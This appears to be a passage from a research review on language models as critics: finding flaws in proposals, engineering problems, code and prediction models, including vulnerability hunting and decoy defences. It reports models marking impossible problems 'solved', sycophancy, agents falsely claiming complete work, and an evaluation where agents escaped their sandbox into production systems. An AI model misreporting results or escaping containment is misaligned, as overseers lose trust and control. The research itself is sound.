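- The prompt combines all of this help.

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored higher when told that a flaw existed. Telling them its category added the largest further gain for both. The critiques also helped, especially for Opus 4.7, even though they didn't reveal that anyone had altered a design. Opus 4.7 did best with everything combined, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing more once it knew the category.

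Ebadian and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a problem but don't give it enough weight. The gain from telling a model only that a flaw exists fits this well, since the model still isn't told where to look. The gain from naming the category is more ambiguous. A model that knows it is looking for data leakage can ignore most of the proposal, so the hint may help it see the flaw as much as it helps it give the flaw enough weight.

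Part of the improvement may also be an artefact of how the pairs were selected. The 896 pairs were ones that at least one of three models, including these two, had got wrong with the ordinary prompt. Some of those errors were probably chance and would have been fixed by a second attempt without any help. But the selection can't easily explain why one variant beat another, so the extra gain from the category is probably real.

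On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model with an adjustable effort setting also became more accurate as it used more computation, though the gains shrank at higher settings. At its lowest setting, Opus 5 matched or beat most other models at their highest, so raising the effort setting was a poor substitute for using a better model.

### Impossible engineering problems

A model in *Tampered ML* had to choose one of two designs and could not refuse both. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied cases where the right response is to object. They wrote 30 solvable mechanics problems and changed one number or assumption in each to make an impossible twin. Two independent calculation methods confirmed every answer and showed that each twin was physically impossible, so these flaws are much less open to dispute than those in the machine-learning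 proposals.

In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Under the given loads, the left end must lift off by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this. The impossible version changes only that reading, to 2.84 mm below the starting position. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

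Four models each handled this twin differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 pointed it out too, but ignored the gauge, solved the rest of the problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported "solved", but neither had clearly seen the flaw. Sonnet 5 claimed that the gauge confirmed that the beam was still touching the bed, and Haiku 4.5 used the impossible reading in its calculation without questioning it.

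Yang and Wang ran 14 models on all 30 twins. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every one, so a model can catch all of these flaws. Three other recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject the twin in 12 of their 90 combined replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a repaired version of the problem and still reported the original as "solved". In the twelfth, the model also stated the flaw, but its numbers did not fit any possible state of the beam.

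Whether the repaired answers are failures depends on who uses them. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the contradiction and get a sensible answer, which may be more useful than a refusal. A program that read only the status would record a solved problem. In five of the 11 replies, the model also left the repair out of the field for giving a reason and mentioned it only in the surrounding prose. There were also only 12 cases, eight of them from the beam problem with the gauge.

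Weaker and older models more often failed to see the flaw. Sonnet 5 did the calculation that should have exposed it in 14 of the 30 twins but then drew the wrong conclusion. Haiku 4.5 neither checked nor mentioned the flaw in 21 of them. Even the seven best solvers missed 43 flaws on a separate set of easier, single-topic problems, and in 25 of these cases they never examined the faulty premise. Perhaps models check routine problems less, but the two sets also contained different kinds of flaws, which might explain the difference. Two AI models sorted these replies into categories and agreed closely, but no human expert checked their labels.

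A model that was good at solving problems was not always good at rejecting impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate test problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible twins, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

### A place to report the flaw

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a problem the model has just repaired and solved. About a day after the first runs, Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models with the status "flawed" instead, and added fields for the type of defect and the reason. They also reran the original format for comparison. Each arrow points from the result with "cannot solve" to the result with "flawed".

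| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new format produced a statistically significant increase in rejections for three of the four models. The exception was Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected nearly everything. But three models also solved fewer of the valid problems. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems, having rejected none before. When a pair counts only if the model got both versions right, three models improved greatly and Sonnet 5.5 did not meaningfully change.

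Opus 5's low starting point is odd because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest with the original format. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or Opus 5 simply varies that much. They also didn't check the new replies for signs that the model had noticed the flaws, so the 11-out-of-12 finding applies only to the first runs.

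Besides letting the models report flaws they had already noticed, the format may have prompted them to look for flaws. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, yet it rejected all 30 twins once "flawed" was an option, probably because being asked for the type of defect made it check for one. In a smaller test on nine pairs, five models rejected 43 of 45 impossible problems when the prompt told them to check the statement, and also 43 when only the status field was changed. They had rejected 18 with neither change, though those runs were made at a different time.

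### Is helpfulness tuning the cause?

Models may see flaws but have learned from helpfulness tuning not to press them. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues of the comparisons Anthropic had used to train assistants. As Yao and colleagues recount, Sharma's team found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. We can't tell from these preferences alone how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from training on them.

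In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning first trains an untuned model on example prompts and responses. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better-rated of two answers, and some models get further training after that. The table gives the range across the three models.

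| Measure of sycophancy | Untuned | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Flatters the user or avoids direct advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which predicts an increase only where agreeing answers receive higher rewards. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for an earlier open model, whose internal responses to a user's cues were largely in place after supervised fine-tuning.

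Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause. Helpfulness tuning could still be, because it also includes supervised fine-tuning. The largest increases in the table come at that stage, when the models learn to behave like assistants. Developers choose the fine-tuning examples, so their choices may be more to blame than users' preferences.

The first row of the table points the other way, since the untuned models gave up correct answers most often. Yao and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but they gave models objections without reasons, while Yang and colleagues used objections that grew stronger and eventually included a made-up citation. Yao and colleagues also warn that counting changed answers doesn't separate how far an objection moves a model from how firmly the model held its original answer.

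These experiments don't settle whether helpfulness tuning makes models worse critics, mainly because they measure whether a model gives in to a user, not whether it finds and reports flaws in a document. They also leave out helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual safety training. A good test would have untuned, helpful-only and fully tuned versions of the same model review the same documents with known flaws. Even that comparison would need care, because untuned models follow instructions poorly.

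The two October experiments give some reason to doubt that helpfulness tuning is the main problem. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are commercial assistants that have presumably had a lot of this tuning, and they rejected every impossible problem. In *Tampered ML*, the prompt did not suggest that the user had written or preferred either design, so the model had no user opinion to agree with. Tuning may still have given models a general preference for detailed, conventional writing because raters like it, but Ebadian and colleagues didn't test this.

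### Gentle corrections and generous reviews

Even when a model objects, it may do so too gently for anyone to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor asked for help finding sources related to it.

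The models objected less often when asked for sources than when asked for a check, though this gap varied a lot between models. They objected in 65.3% of their responses to requests for sources. In 29.4% of those responses, they mixed the correction with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its responses. Many corrections were also indirect, such as calling a false claim an oversimplification. A study with 300 people suggested that corrections like these may not change a reader's mistaken belief.

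Most models therefore recognised more false statements than they challenged. An adversarial critic is better placed to challenge flaws because its task is much closer to the direct question than to the request for sources. But the same model may well leave flaws unchallenged if someone asks it to improve a paper or find related work. A hurried reader could also miss a serious objection in a report that opens with praise.

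Models that review papers also show some leniency, but only towards certain papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model review 100 human-written papers alongside model-written papers on the same topics. The model-written papers won 66% of the comparisons and the human-written ones won 26%, a preference that human judges did not share. The model-written papers also contained predicted results instead of real ones, because running the experiments would have taken too long. The reviewing model repeatedly gave low scores to some human-written papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness, even though people found those papers valuable. Li and colleagues trace both patterns to a preference for the writing style of models and an aversion to critical statements. This looks more like misplaced criticism than general politeness.

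An author's name can also make a model's review more lenient. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten published papers under invented names or with no name. Adding a name and university to the same text reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. A leading journal had already accepted these papers, so the extra leniency may not have been a mistake, but the name should not have affected the review.

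Howell and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, which found that reviews written with a model's help were more lenient. When models wrote the whole review, the scores were too similar to separate good papers from bad ones. The leniency of the assisted reviews could be partly due to which reviewers choose to use a model, since lenient reviewers might be keener to save time.

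### Describing code as safe

Software reviewers rarely see code without context, such as who wrote it, what an earlier scan reported or what their employer wants them to check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed only this context and kept the code the same. They tested eight models on vulnerable and safe code in three programming languages.

Each piece of information had a reassuring version and an alarming one. The code's author was either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, an earlier analysis had called the code either safe or vulnerable, and the task was worded as either a routine check or a hunt for threats. The researchers measured susceptibility by how far a model's recall and false-alarm rate shifted between the two versions. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier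 verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models reported fewer vulnerabilities after reassurance, though a few reacted the opposite way to the author or the earlier verdict.

The alarming prompt raised false alarms by nearly as much as recall, so these results don't show that it makes a model a better critic. Suppose a reviewer flags 60 of 100 vulnerable programs and 30 of 100 safe ones, and an alarming prompt raises these numbers to 75 and 45. Recall rises from 60% to 75%, but precision falls from 67% to 63%. The reviewer is more willing to flag programs but no better at telling vulnerable ones from safe ones.

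The models' explanations support this interpretation. After an alarming cue, they often changed a verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual vulnerability, so they don't seem to have been holding back a flaw they had already found. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, though, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. The cues also influenced verdicts more when spotting the vulnerability required working out what the code does than when it had a recognisable pattern. In the engineering experiment, by contrast, Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 impossible problems to rejecting all 30, without rejecting any valid ones. Encouraging a model to press harder works well when it can already tell good from bad, but otherwise produces mostly noise.

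Other results on reassuring text are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one study in which false safety claims in code comments helped vulnerable code get past model reviewers. Hiding the comments protected the reviewers better than telling them to distrust the claims. The paper also cites a 100-sample experiment by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. A test of that size could miss a modest effect, and a comment inside the code may influence a model less than an instruction or an earlier scan. We can't assume that every reassuring sentence will fool a current model.

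### Missing knowledge, answer formats and scoring

Some models give in because they don't know the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions with and without a suggested wrong answer. The models were usually more likely to adopt the suggestion if their original answer had been wrong. For example, when OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned step by step, it followed a user's suggestion in 7.0% of cases where its original answer had been wrong and 1.3% of cases where it had been right. These are old models, but the pattern makes sense, since a model with no firm answer has little reason to resist a suggestion.

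Step-by-step reasoning generally made the models less sycophantic, but it sometimes hid the sycophancy that remained. When a model still adopted the wrong suggestion, it could invent facts or make calculation errors that led to the suggested answer, which then looked like a reasoned conclusion rather than a concession. We therefore can't always tell whether a critic saw a flaw by reading its reasoning.

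Missing knowledge explains the engineering failures less well. In the first runs, Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 30 valid problems but rejected only five of their impossible twins. It could do the calculation in most cases, and the "flawed" status later led it to reject all 30 impossible twins. It seems to have failed mainly because it didn't check the premise or didn't act on what it found.

The answer format matters, but its effects are hard to predict. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that had to defend correct answers against a user's objection. When they moved the instruction about how to format the reply from the objection to the original question, and reworded it slightly, one model gave up its answer 19.0 percentage points more often and the other 7.8 points less often. They also found that such tests are easy to misread, because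 naming an answer in the objection, whether right or wrong, raised the rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 14 to 50 points. Yang and colleagues took their test of giving up correct answers from the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues were auditing, which is another reason to treat the first row of that table cautiously.

Models may also learn from scoring to answer when they should object. Yang and Wang cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right earns an average of *p* points by answering and none by declining, so it should always answer. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering earns an average of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), and declining is better whenever *p* is below *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of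 one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

A model trained mostly on solvable problems would rarely have been rewarded for saying that a problem has no correct answer. Yang and Wang also cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found that models comply with illogical requests they know to be wrong, and that explicit permission to refuse makes some of them reject more. Both explanations fit the replies in which a model named a contradiction and then reported the problem as solved, though Yang and Wang did not design their experiment to test either. Neither explains why models in *Tampered ML* gave a design credit for disclosing its own flaw, because choosing the sound design would also have answered the question.

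## How well do models find faults in software by attacking it?

Models have a better record against software than against papers or safety arguments. During 2026 they found hundreds of serious flaws in programs that people had been testing for decades. This was partly because the models had improved, and partly because a critic can run a program to see whether it fails. Running the program can show whether a reported flaw is real, but not how many flaws the critic missed. The evidence on missed flaws is thinner and less encouraging.

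### Reading code and running it

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested how well eight models, including GPT-4, could find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in 228 pieces of code. The researchers wrote 48 of these pieces in pairs, one vulnerable and one fixed. The models could read the code but not run it.

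Every model tested had a high false-alarm rate and flagged fixed code as still vulnerable. Every model also changed some of its answers between runs, and correct verdicts often came with wrong explanations. Even the most advanced models could give wrong answers in 26% of cases when functions or variables were renamed, and in 17% when library functions were added.

Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the results showed some promise, but there were too many false alarms to do this at scale.

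In the newer approach, the model can test whether a possible flaw is real. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method. The model gets a program and its source code on an isolated machine. It reads the code, predicts where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. If the prediction is wrong, the model can add code that shows what the program is doing, revise the prediction and try again. It finishes by reporting either no flaw or a flaw with an input that triggers it.

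A failed attempt therefore gives the model useful information, and most false alarms never reach a person. This works best for memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer detects these errors as the program runs, so confirming them hardly depends on the model's judgment. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all 112 were real. By contrast, nobody knows how many of the comments on Litvak's psychology papers were correct.

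Prompting a model to be suspicious is also safer when it can run the program. Mozilla tells the model that a particular part of the code contains a bug and asks it to build a test that triggers the bug. A model that could only read the code would probably respond with more false alarms, as models did when Shahriar and colleagues gave them alarming prompts. When a model has to produce a failing test, an unfounded suspicion uses computing time but doesn't waste an engineer's time, because the test doesn't fail.

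### What a crash can confirm

Many flaws don't cause a crash. For example, one of the Firefox bugs would have let an attacker who had taken over a web page's process send any image to the browser's more privileged main process. This is dangerous only if the code that decodes images also has a flaw. Mozilla notes that finding the bug required reasoning about which inputs to trust, which is difficult to automate.

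Flaws that a memory checker cannot confirm may be common. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool used in a huge number of other products. He reports that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year, and that a programming language that prevents memory errors would probably have prevented only 14 of them (Stenberg, 2026). A memory checker would therefore probably have confirmed only a small share. For the others, someone has to decide what the program should do before a test can show that it does something else.

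A crash also doesn't show that a bug matters for security. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying that its work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one Firefox release. Many of the 112 confirmed bugs were therefore presumably either ordinary bugs or security bugs that Mozilla fixed in other releases. The gap between confirmed bugs and security bugs was wider for curl. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes 45 reports from an Anthropic service that scans open-source programs. The maintainers judged 41 of them to be real bugs but only five to be vulnerabilities. That share depends partly on how they define a vulnerability, since they had decided to stop counting far-fetched problems.

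Anthropic tries to deal with this by having a second copy of the model check whether each finding is real and important, then sending the most severe findings to outside experts. In 198 reviewed reports, the experts' severity rating matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and was within one level 98% of the time. But the experts mostly saw findings that the model had rated highly, so the agreement may not extend to the rest.

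A working exploit, which shows what an attacker could do with a flaw, is stronger proof than a crash. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are quite separate abilities. Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

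### What models found in 2026

Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger the bug. Before Mozilla published these ratings, SecurityWeek guessed in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) that many of the bugs were minor, because the official advisory credited only three to Claude. Mozilla later explained that it groups bugs found internally under shared entries.

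Mozilla usually bases a high rating on the kind of crash and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, so these ratings don't mean that Mythos Preview found 180 ways to take over a computer. Firefox also has several layers of defence, so an attacker would normally need to combine several bugs. For some of the bugs, the model was allowed to assume an attacker had already broken through the first layer.

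The rise from 22 fixes with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview is a poor measure of how much the model improved, because in between Mozilla built its own system for running many searches in parallel, removing duplicates and passing findings to engineers. Mozilla attributes the rise to both better models and better methods.

Carlini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second, and one at the third. Mythos Preview found more flaws than either, but its larger advantage was in how far it could exploit them. It caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the highest,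 where the attacker gains full control of what the program does.

Anthropic is describing its own product, and outsiders can't yet check most of its claims. Carlini and colleagues claim to have found thousands of additional serious vulnerabilities, but fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been fully patched when they wrote, so they withheld the details. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so they can later prove they had those reports. The Firefox results are more convincing because Mozilla had to fix the bugs.

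Other developers' models have also found unknown flaws. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation found and exploited such a flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that such attacks can work outside a laboratory, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

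### Were these flaws subtle?

Some of the flaws were old. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. Two of the Firefox bugs were 15 and 20 years old.

These flaws survived careful searches, which suggests they were subtle. Their age alone would be weak evidence of that, because a flaw can survive for decades if nobody looks for it. Developers test FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg.

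Even so, that flaw is fairly simple. FFmpeg numbers the sections of a video frame and uses 65,535 to mean that no section is present. Normal videos have only a few sections per frame, but a frame with enough of them will have a real section numbered 65,535. Similarly, one of the Firefox bugs needed a table with more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed it for years, even though the test that triggered it was extremely small. Random inputs rarely reach such limits, but someone reading the code can notice them, so these flaws were perhaps easier to find by patient reading than by fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues also rate the FFmpeg flaw as less than critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

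The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because seeing it requires combining several facts, none of which is alarming by itself. The code checked one end of a range of numbers but not the other, which was normally harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if a number was both below one value and above a larger one. Both conditions could appear true at once because the missing check allowed numbers so extreme that the computer's comparisons gave wrong answers. A programmer could reasonably have assumed that no number would meet both conditions and looked no further.

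Finding several of the Firefox bugs also required combining facts from distant parts of the program. The 15-year-old bug depended on a limit on nested function calls, custom properties that scripts can add to page elements, and how the browser frees unused memory. Fukui's models did much worse at finding contradictions between distant sections when each copy saw only part of a document. Agents that attack software can open other files as needed, which may explain why distance mattered less here.

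We can't tell how typical these examples are. Mozilla described only 12 of its bugs in detail, and Carlini and colleagues chose the examples they found most interesting. Mozilla also says that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 of its bugs, but few such researchers are available, and none had reported these bugs.

### What models missed

Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl in early May 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026), a community effort then found 18 more, which the maintainers fixed in one release. Four were medium severity and 14 were low, and one had been in the code since March 2001.

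If all 18 were already there when Mythos Preview examined curl, it found one flaw out of at least 19, or about 5%. This estimate is rough because we don't know how long Anthropic ran the model on curl, and some of the people who found the 18 may have used models. But the flaw from 2001 was certainly in the code at the time. The maintainers have kept finding more flaws. Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a release due on October 14 will fix 22, one of them serious enough to bring the release date forward.

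If a model finds few faults in a program, that is only weak evidence that the program is safe. A record of what the model tried is more informative, because it can show whether the model looked for a fault and what stopped it. Researchers had previously found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox by altering objects that its privileged code relied on, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects instead of fixing each bug separately. In the logs, the models attempted this kind of escape many times and failed because of that change.

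Repeated attempts also matter. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and they produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

### Several flaws in one file

In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues tested whether models find all the flaws in a file or stop after a few. They had one model plant one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in files from real projects, each perhaps 15 to 20 pages long. Five models, including the one that had planted the flaws, then read the files and listed the kinds of vulnerability they contained, choosing from a standard list of 25. The models could not run the code.

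Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, gave these results on files written in C:

| Flaws planted in the file | Recall | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 54.8% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 44.1% | 2.2 |
| 9 | 38.6% | 3.5 |

The other four models showed the same pattern on C files. Pushkar and colleagues describe it as giving up after finding a few issues. That description doesn't fully fit the last column, where the model reported more flaws as the number present rose, though its count grew far too slowly. Recall also fell most steeply between one flaw and three, while the list of answers was still short.

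Part of the drop may come from the test's design. The planting model had to insert all nine flaws at once, and if some didn't work, the answer key would include flaws that weren't there. Some of the 25 categories also overlap, including two for command injection, so a model might describe two planted flaws with one label. Precision was almost exactly 100% in nearly every test, which is hard to believe for real code that presumably had flaws of its own. The tables also give one model identical results for C and Python, which looks like a copying error.

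Python is an exception to the pattern. Meta's Llama 3.3 found 51.1% of the flaws in Python files with one flaw and 59.4% in those with nine, so under-counting is not a fixed property of these models.

Newer models seem less prone to stop early, at least when checking papers. GPT-5.5 caught an average of about seven of the ten errors in each of Litvak's psychology papers. For software, Anthropic and Mozilla give each agent a specific file to search and run many agents in parallel. This should also reduce the problem, because no single agent has to list every flaw. But neither has published recall on files with a known number of flaws, so we can't say how much this helps.

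### One hundred attacks on the same target

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how much a model's success varies on an unchanged task. He set up a machine with three services, each with a simple, well-known weakness, and had four models attack it 100 times each. The models could issue up to 25 rounds of commands. The instructions listed the stages of the attack, and the control program pushed a model forward if it got stuck.

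| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Different attack paths in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

Gemini was the most reliable attacker, but GPT-4o-mini varied the most in the sequence of stages its runs followed. Claude's results are not comparable with the others because an outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and Erdem accidentally ran it with a setting that makes a model's output more random.

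Variety could hardly help in this test, because there were only three weaknesses to find and every model could find them. On a program with many unknown flaws, a critic that tries something different each time might find more over 100 runs even if it fails more often. One hint of this is that in 49 runs GPT-4o-mini took login details it had found on one service and tried them on another, which Gemini never did. Erdem warns that GPT-4o-mini's longer runs might explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini also broke into at least one service in every run, while Gemini broke into none in eight runs because it gave up when a first scan suggested that the machine was switched off.

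Qwen, the weakest model, declared the attack complete too early in 52 of its runs. In 51 of these it had already broken into one or two services, and it seems to have treated that partial success as the end of the job. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 21 runs. Smyth and colleagues' agents similarly claimed complete reviews when they had left files unopened.

These are small or older models attacking easy targets, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. The variation in the results is more useful, because studies of this kind typically run each model between one and ten times, according to a survey Erdem cites. With a true success rate of 56%, ten runs would give three to eight successes about 95% of the time. A study that small could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

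### What false leads cost

Testing removes false alarms from a critic's report, but the critic still has to spend time on them. Zhang and colleagues analysed 300 runs in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source programs for flaws. An average run produced 32 suspicions, and the model started checking 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of these checks without reaching a conclusion. Checking took 73.8% of the time, and checking one suspicion took about 11 times as long as forming it. These two time figures are somewhat high because the researchers counted ambiguous steps as checking.

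Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a defender could exploit this. They added five decoys to each program. Each decoy looked like a known type of vulnerability but could never be triggered. This is difficult because a decoy must be safe, but the attacker will ignore it if its safety is obvious from the code.

Their solution uses problems from cryptography. In one version, the program reaches the dangerous-looking code only if some input x satisfies

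x² ≡ A (mod N)

The condition is that x² must leave the same remainder as A when divided by N. The defender makes N by multiplying two large secret primes and chooses A so that no x meets the condition. Anyone who knows the primes can confirm this quickly. An attacker who sees only N and A has no better known method than finding the primes, which is impractical for numbers of the size the researchers used. They disguised the condition as ordinary input processing.

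Researchers tested five open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 70 versions of 33 programs. Each model had three hours per program, with and without decoys, and a flaw counted only if the model produced an input that caused a distinct crash. With decoys present, the models confirmed 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws. They devoted 31% to 52% of their output to the decoys, and the models that devoted more had larger drops in confirmed real flaws.

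The model found fewer real flaws because checking plausible suspicions took effort away from the search. The extra code alone doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers inserted code that looked harmless instead of the full decoys, the model still read it, but the number of real flaws it found fell far less. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash suspected that a path was a decoy but kept going back to it, and submitted five tests that all failed.

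The researchers ran each combination only once, and they left out Claude and GPT models, which refused the task. The models with the best records on Firefox and OpenBSD may be better or worse at dropping a false lead. The researchers also designed the decoys to be as hard to dismiss as possible, so ordinary code should waste less of a critic's time. But Qwen3.8-Flash abandoned most of its checks even without decoys, which suggests that ordinary false leads already take up a lot of a critic's time.

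Warning Qwen3.8-Flash in the prompt that the code might contain decoys helped only partly. The model spent less effort on the decoys, but still found 37.2% fewer flaws than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also reduced the number of flaws the model found in the original programs, which had no decoys, probably because the model dismissed some real flaws as decoys.

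## How well do models find faults in AI models and in the tests applied to them?

A critic can run an AI model as easily as it can run a browser, but a faulty model rarely crashes. It gives an ordinary-looking answer, so the critic has to know what the answer should have been. Language models find faults well when they know what kind to look for and can measure it. They do much worse when the fault could be almost any unusual behavior, especially if someone has trained the target not to reveal it.

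### Auditing prediction models by queries alone

The simplest case is a program that turns a patient's details into a predicted risk. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight such programs on records from a trial of stroke patients and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for one group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third made the risk jump suddenly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 programs without knowing which were flawed. It could only submit details of invented patients and analyse the predictions.

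This is the audit, mentioned earlier, in which the model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs but the runs counted as only 24 independent tests. Liu and Yang got that number from a formula for repeated runs:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per program, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same program. The three runs on each program always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 runs gave only as much information as 72/3 = 24 independent runs. Treating all 72 as independent (ρ = 0) would have given a 95% interval of about 88% to 99%, instead of the 80% to 99% that Liu and Yang reported.

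The one flaw that Astra missed was a reversal. To reverse a risk factor, Liu and Yang replaced the program's score f(x) for a patient x with

f′(x) = f(x) − 2(f(x) − f(x₀)) = 2f(x₀) − f(x)

where x₀ is the same patient without the risk factor. A factor that used to add 0.5 to the score now subtracts 0.5, so the flaw is only as large as the factor's original effect. In the missed case that effect averaged 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversals. One miss can't show where Astra's limit lies, but it suggests that the 96% would have been lower if the planted flaws had been smaller. Most were large. In the groups whose risk the programs underestimated, for example, a prediction of 50% became 27%.

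Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script to search for the flaws, and it found all 24. The comparison favored the script, because they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply itself. Still, it shows that a language model isn't needed to find these flaws once someone knows what to search for. The study didn't test the case where a general critic would be most valuable, when nobody knows what kind of flaw to expect, because Astra's prompt also named the three kinds.

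Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean programs. In 11 of those 21, Liu and Yang found no sign of the first problem listed. Across all the programs, 60% of the reports they could check failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang did not find in the program at all.

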